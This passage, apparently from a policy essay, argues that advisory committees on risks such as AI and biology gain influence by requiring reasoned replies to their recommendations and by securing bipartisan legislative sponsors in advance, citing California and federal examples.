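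Officials who think the danger is a hoax could still reject every recommendation in a one-page reply. But they would have to give reasons, which Congress could compare with the committee's evidence, and a later administration would have a list of the recommendations not yet carried out. The biology committee's sponsors left no such list when the government changed.

A recommendation also needs someone in office who wants it. Newsom had asked for the California group's advice, and Wiener had a bill ready for it. Obernolte put his task force's idea into a draft law. A committee can't recruit politicians without damaging its independence, so before the study begins, its sponsor should find at least one legislator from each party willing to introduce a bill if the findings support one. Backing from both parties would give the advice a better chance of surviving an election, or a quarrel like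 the one that may be developing over the FRONTIER Act.
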